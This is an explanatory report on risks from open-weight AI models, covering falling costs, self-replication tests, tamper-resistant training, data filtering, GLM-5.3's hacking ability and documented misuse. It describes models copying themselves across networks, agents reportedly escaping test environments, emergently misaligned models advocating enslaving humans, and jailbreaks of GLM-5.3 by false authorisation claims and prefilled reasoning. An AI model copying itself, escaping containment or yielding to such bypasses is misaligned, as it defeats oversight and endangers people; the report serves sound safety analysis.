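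Once a developer has a good base model, further progress can be fairly cheap. Z.ai said that every improvement in GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from selected answers. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Distilled answers are also most useful in post-training. Since the American agencies accuse both Z.ai and DeepSeek of distillation, the lag between the two countries can't show how fast either developer would have moved alone.

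### Self-copying

In 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could spread themselves over a network. Each model had to find a security flaw in another machine, break in, steal login details, copy a set of weights across and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6% to 19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying Qwen's weights, because Opus is a closed model whose own weights users can't access. Successful copies could then attack other machines.

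The researchers set this task and supplied machines with known types of flaw, so the experiment shows that models can copy themselves but not that they are inclined to. Outside experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques. Copying also has practical limits. A model with 27 billion weights is a 54-gigabyte file at two bytes per weight, and it needs a machine with a powerful, expensive chip, whose owner may well notice someone else using it. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

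### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Most of these routes take time or money, and how much depends on what someone is trying to get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between two policy targets. A policy with a frontier target covers the best models at any given moment, which keep getting more expensive to train. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to restrict a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. That level may be very expensive to reach at first, but it gets cheaper every year afterwards.

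Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in the same way, so that each year a bomb needed less uranium, at a lower enrichment. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more intrusive and less effective.

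The fall in the cost of AI can be written as a formula:

*cost after t years = starting cost ÷ rᵗ*

Here *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If a capability initially costs $100 million to train and *r* is 3, it costs about $400,000 after five years. An *r* of 3 now looks too low. Epoch AI combined models' scores on many tests with data on their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. It concluded that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

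| Years after the first model | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $13,000 |

At the sixfold rate, the cost drops below $1 million after about two and a half years. If Toner's imaginary bomb followed the same rate, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 would fall to about three grams in five years. Soil typically holds around three grams of uranium per tonne, so the top metre of a garden measuring ten metres by ten would contain enough uranium-235.

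The last row is uncertain, because nobody knows whether the rate will hold for five years. Epoch's estimate also covers only the compute for training, and the costs of salaries, data and failed experiments may not fall as quickly. On the other hand, chips do more work per dollar each year, which would make the total cost fall faster. Even in the slower column, a capability that starts at $100 million is within the budget of a successful criminal gang by the fifth year. Most people who want it won't have to train a model at all, because they can download one that someone else has paid for.

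The price of using a model also falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote, collected current and historical prices for running models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

Toner concludes that limits on chip exports could plausibly reduce the number of countries able to build the clusters needed for frontier training, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. But these limits cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner's argument covers misuse but not loss of control, where the most capable models may matter more than the cheap ones.

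### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking a new open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones needing ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

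AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided. The main simulation involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than another closed model of about that age. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations.

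Other measurements are close to this. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on its cyber index. Lyptus Research put the lag for open models at about 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. So the narrowing that AISI found may not last. A fair estimate of the lag is about half a year for hacking and somewhat less for general ability.

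In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open models can. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

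These lags also can't show how long open developers will take to match the latest closed model, only how old a closed model they have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a general index of ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Ruberry reports that by September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If so, an open developer had caught up in about four months, faster than Epoch's estimate implies.

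### Hardware a person can own

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so their lag understates how long an ability takes to reach home users. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this longer delay by looking at models small enough to run on one top-of-the-line gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The limit was about 40 billion weights. A model that size takes up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, shrinks it to 20 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

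Models of this size performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch lists no later one.

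An attacker can rent hardware instead of owning it, and running an open model can be very cheap. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open models. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, but at that price an attacker can afford to run it many times. Renting does leave a trail of payments.

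Test scores also leave out much of the work of a real attack. AISI's specialists set up the software that let each model act, and their simulated attacks began with access to a network that nobody was defending. A novice with the same weights would have to set up the software, get into the network and avoid being caught. An experienced gang might do better than the tests suggest, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. AISI also measured only hacking. The delay could be quite different in biology, where someone trying to make a pathogen also needs a laboratory and practice at working in one.

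## Can a downloadable model be made to stay safe?

Most safeguards on a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's computers, are outside the model. For example, the filter that blocks a request about nerve agents is usually a separate program. A developer can publish that program along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer.

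A developer can update or withdraw a model for everyone only while it holds every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month.

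Any protection that survives publication therefore has to be in the weights. Learned refusals are, but training adds them late and leaves most of the model's earlier knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a poison has usually still learned the chemistry, and a little further training brings the answers back. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so anyone who wants such a model can download one.

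### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals last by training models to resist later changes. In one well-known method, TAR, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful answers, checks how harmful its answers become, and adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that a dangerous topic triggers scrambled internal activity instead of the pattern that used to produce an answer.

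Papers proposing such defences often reported that they held through thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after a small batch of examples.) One reason for the difference is that an attack's success depends heavily on its settings, such as the size of each adjustment, so a defence can look strong because its inventors tested only a few settings.

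In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched the settings much more thoroughly. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, in nine ways. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. That limit matters because heavy tampering can make a model answer any request but leave it too damaged to answer well. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests.

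All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score of a Llama model with eight billion weights from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also cut that model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it, partly because the model stopped answering in the required format. Few developers would publish a model in that state. Size didn't help either, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

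The defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One defence, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same kind of defence left scores of 0.82 or more. So this kind of training might protect an owner who accidentally trains on some harmful data, but it barely slows someone trying to remove the safeguards.

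### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training starts, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total. A small language model then checked the rest for dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

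The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On the repaired test, the filtered models scored far lower than an unfiltered one. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

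However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost only about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They are more hopeful that attackers would struggle to find the text they need. The public dataset they used for the attack, together with its companion datasets and tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

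That hope fails where the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models clearly worse at such predictions for viruses but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for at most $79, even in the largest model, which had three billion weights.

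Retraining a bigger model should cost more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so retraining a model 100 times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* on the same text would cost around $5,000. It is unclear whether a bigger model would also need more text. The share of the original training data needed for recovery grew with model size in the protein models, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that it shrank with size in small language models.

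Rathi and Radford also tried a finer filter, which removes individual words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Restoring the knowledge removed by the finer filter took 13 times as much text as restoring knowledge erased after training by a leading method. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

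The newest method goes further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

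| Weights in the model | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million |

The growing advantage in the last column is encouraging, because the models that people worry about are hundreds of times larger. But two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, and 0.01% of the text that the largest of these models was trained on. The advantage over word-by-word filtering on medical exam questions also disappeared when the attack lasted longer. These totals aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used different models, a different subject and a different test of recovery.

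Commercial developers may also filter too lightly to make a difference. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

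### What users can put back, and what developers can't remove

An owner can get around a filter without any training by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a summary of a relevant paper before each one. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but every defence failed when the researchers combined the summaries with further training.

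O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about a single paper, but it is less convincing for a novice who has fifty papers and can't tell which matter. A model that was never trained on the subject might be a poor guide too, since experts search the literature better than beginners do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models with search tools also search less well when they lack knowledge of the subject.

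Hacking is a harder case because the skill doesn't come from a separate body of dangerous text. Finding a security flaw in a payment system takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. A developer could leave manuals for specific attacks out of the training data, but leaving out programming would ruin the product. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that even the manuals may matter little. When Wallace and colleagues looked at why the model failed at hacking tasks, they mostly found general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses so that models can do office work, and each improvement is likely to make the models better at hacking too.

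Filtering training data does just as little to prevent fraud. Writing a convincing message to a lonely stranger takes fluency and patience, which a model learns from almost all of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but is poor at controlling general tendencies such as abusiveness or willingness to help with harm.

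### Testing for the worst case before release

A developer that can't stop people from altering a model can at least test what an altered version could do before releasing the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, expert data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which removed almost all refusals and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

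The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly above o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's own tests and below it on the others. The two scored about the same on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The altered model was still worse than human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training on 264 hacking puzzles did little to improve the model's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

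OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern "High", which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions fell short of "High" in biology and hacking. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

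That was a reasonable decision on the evidence, but the evidence dates quickly because the weights stay available and attackers can keep improving their methods and tools for years after a test. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its performance. They also warn that if each release is judged by how little it adds to existing models, a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release seeming dangerous enough to stop. They thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

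Few other developers seem to have tried anything similar. When Casper and colleagues first circulated their review in 2025, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. They also found no standard procedure for running them. Unless a law requires these tests, a developer in a hurry can skip them. Outsiders can examine a model after release, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but by then people have already downloaded it.

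### Misalignment by accident

Özcan and colleagues warned that owners can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and Hossain and colleagues have since measured the effect. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a Llama model with eight billion weights averaged 0.35 on their scale of harmfulness, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues had searched for the settings that did the most damage, so an ordinary owner would probably do less damage.

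Filtering holds up much better against fine-tuning on ordinary text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but it can't add virology that the text doesn't contain.

Losing refusals makes a model more obedient to bad requests, but fine-tuning can also make a model malicious. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this way. The effect vanished when the users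 in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class, so the code alone can't explain it. The model seems to have learned to behave like the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users. An open-weight Qwen model showed the same effect more weakly. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion weights.

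Few honest owners would deliberately train a model on sabotage, but a firm might train one on years of its own careless code, or a health forum on its members' worst advice, without checking what the examples have in common. These experiments mainly recorded alarming answers to questions, which are much less serious than a model carrying out a plan that nobody can stop. They are still a reason for caution about giving a model that its owner has altered control of a bank account or a server. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the damage, but the owner would have to notice it first.

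### How much time built-in safety buys

Built-in safety measures work best against people who aren't trying to defeat them. They can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model through years of ordinary adaptation, and they can make the published version refuse someone who asks for help on impulse. But refusals and training to resist tampering add at most hours of work for a person with some skill and a few chips, and one such person can publish the altered copy for everyone else to use.

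Filtering a model well could lengthen the delay before a novice can use a downloadable model to make a pathogen. The delay ends when somebody with the right data retrains the model and shares it, or when another developer publishes an equally capable model without the filter. Nobody has measured how long the retraining would take in practice. Open-weight developers tend to match each other within months, so one company's filter might add months of delay, and a longer delay would require nearly all of them to filter. For hacking and fraud, the delay is close to zero. These methods also don't address a model's own aims, although a filtered model that escaped its owner's control would at least contain less information about making a pathogen.

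## What harm have freely available models done so far?

If safeguards on a downloadable model add so little delay, harm from the most capable ones should soon appear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build exploits (working attacks on flaws in software) without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders because it expected criminals to misuse such a model. At the end of August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some of the same tasks. People who had predicted serious damage if Mythos became public could now compare their predictions with events.

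### GLM-5.3 and the model Anthropic withheld

Z.ai wrote in its release notes for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and the company held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, Axios reported. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, not only the partners of a few closed-model companies.

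Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had a model with strong abilities and almost no effective safeguards. Blanco (2026) reports the results in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. One test used known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%.

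GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never managed that in the same test. CAISI had judged in July that the two models were about equally good at hacking. So in about ten weeks, Z.ai went from a model that always failed at this task to one that sometimes succeeded.

Anthropic also had a security expert work with GLM-5.3. In a day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another case, it turned a publicly known flaw into a working exploit for $20.40.

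The safeguards were easy to bypass in Anthropic's simulations. Telling the model it was part of an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, so that it appeared to have already decided to help, worked 92% of the time. A copy with weights altered to remove its tendency to refuse helped every time. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on rented chips to make that copy, and other developers had put similar ones online within days of the model's release.

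None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. That comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai, because outsiders can't edit Claude's weights. The 100% figure results from publishing the weights, while the 64% depends more on how well Z.ai trained its model. The simulation didn't run any code, so it measured the model's willingness to help, not whether the attacks would have worked.

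Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think free Chinese models are dangerous. But other testers broadly agree with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI, in an assessment dated 17 September, called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own rivalry with China. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits. The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, more than any other open model the firm had tested. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks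 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but still well behind it at building exploits, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). So the model the public got in August was close to the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but noticeably weaker than the best closed model at the time.

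### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repaired code usually becomes public before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to identify the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead.

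The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information public on the release date and up to 48 hours. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours.

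After finding the repaired flaw, the model still had to build a working attack. In one attempt it worked out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. No company hosting the model refused any of this. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could give the same description.

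The $1,000 excludes most of what the researchers spent. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment to attack. A criminal would have to pay for some of that too, though probably only once. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and never broke into it. Every attack on the most recent Firefox versions depended on an additional, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make later attacks of this kind harder.

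An attacker would also need to get people to visit the page and then profit from the files. Still, the experiment is the best evidence so far that a freely available model can do skilled offensive work against a product that 200 million people use. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### The October wave of security flaws

A burst of critical flaws came to light that month, which some people called "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and on 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*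 (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

Open-weight models don't seem to have caused this emergency. The researchers who reported the PHP flaws found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and were trying to get them fixed. An attacker with a similar model could have found the flaws first and kept them secret, and nobody can rule out that one did.

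Organisations recorded more than 100,000 security flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share still amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If VulnCheck measured both years in the same way, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, as has the number on record. Attackers also may not exploit some of this autumn's flaws until next year, which would raise the share. But the figures don't measure damage, so an attack that one company stops in an hour counts the same as one that closes a hospital. They also don't show which attackers used AI, let alone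 whether they used an open model.

### Which models attackers have used

Most of the well-documented AI hacking involves closed models, and restricting open weights would not have prevented any of the following incidents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that one victim was Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open models.

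Less harm has been documented from open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for gathering information and documents on infected computers. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The hackers could easily have written the commands themselves. A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but the program turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

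In June 2026, the AI-written exploits and malware in circulation were still often poor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

But this record is badly skewed. Anthropic could describe the attacks in 2025 because its staff could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do. When a gang runs GLM-5.3 on its own server, nobody outside the gang can see those requests. Investigators may recover the malicious code afterwards, but they often can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. LAMEHUG was an exception because the malware contacted a hosted copy of Qwen over the internet.

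Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this privacy makes open models more useful to criminals than a restricted model such as Mythos. A criminal operation involves many tasks, from breaking in to spreading across a victim's network, and no single task holds most gangs back. A fairly good model that helps with all of these tasks, without a company monitoring its use, might help gangs more than a brilliant one that finds rare flaws. The argument is plausible, but it mostly describes what gangs could do, and the public evidence that they are doing it is weak.

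The clearest harm from freely available models so far has been to the people shown in abusive AI-generated images and videos, and it doesn't depend on hacking or frontier models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It has warned since 2023 that offenders download open image generators and run them offline, where no company can detect them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to make fake images of particular people. Nearly all of those people were women, and users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. Closed services produce abusive images too, so open models are responsible for only part of the problem.

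### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long worked on open models, argued in early October that the warnings about them had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos alarming, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but of familiar kinds. He also thought the people raising the alarm had made a testable prediction, that open models would cripple important computer systems.

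Some readers objected that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) answered by quoting people who had come close to doing so. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote, much more cautiously, that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought attackers with Mythos would cause "chaos".

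A more serious problem with the argument is that GLM-5.3 came out in August, while the claim is about April. In the months between, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Mythos's weights had been public from the start, attackers and defenders would have begun searching on the same day. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, so the defenders' head start may have been less useful than it looks from that number. Even so, we can't tell from a quiet September, after several months of preparation, whether April would have been quiet or disastrous without that preparation.

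Lambert became less sure in October. In a podcast on the 25th, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, discussed whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and admitted to not being an expert on hacking. "Fine" now seemed to Lambert a poor word for what was coming, since software companies would have to change how they work, at considerable expense. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert still held that attacks need several things to go right, that people are good at muddling through, and that open models help defenders as well as attackers.

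This seems about right as a description of what has happened so far, but the record is very short. By early December GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a little over three months. Suppose that disasters caused by such models would arrive at random, at some steady average rate. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then

*P(none) = e^(−rate × t)*

and for three months, or a quarter of a year, it comes to:

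| True rate of disasters | Chance of none in three months |
|---|---|
| One a month | 5% |
| One every three months | 37% |
| One a year | 78% |
| One every ten years | 98% |

Three quiet months are good evidence against a prediction of immediate and constant chaos, but almost no evidence against a prediction of one disaster a year, because most three-month periods would be quiet even at that rate.

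Assuming a steady rate probably makes the lack of reported harm look more reassuring than it is. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and a company can take months to notice that someone has broken in. The models also keep improving, so we couldn't infer much about GLM-5.3's successors from its own good record. When Ament and colleagues published their Firefox results at the end of October, Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within days, and early test results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

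### Biological misuse

No publicly known biological attack has involved significant help from an AI model, open or closed. The evidence comes from experiments, and models have done much better in those run on a computer than in those run in a laboratory.

In a small trial that Anthropic described in May 2025, people without specialist training had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems relevant to weapons. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting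 the information despite the models' safeguards.

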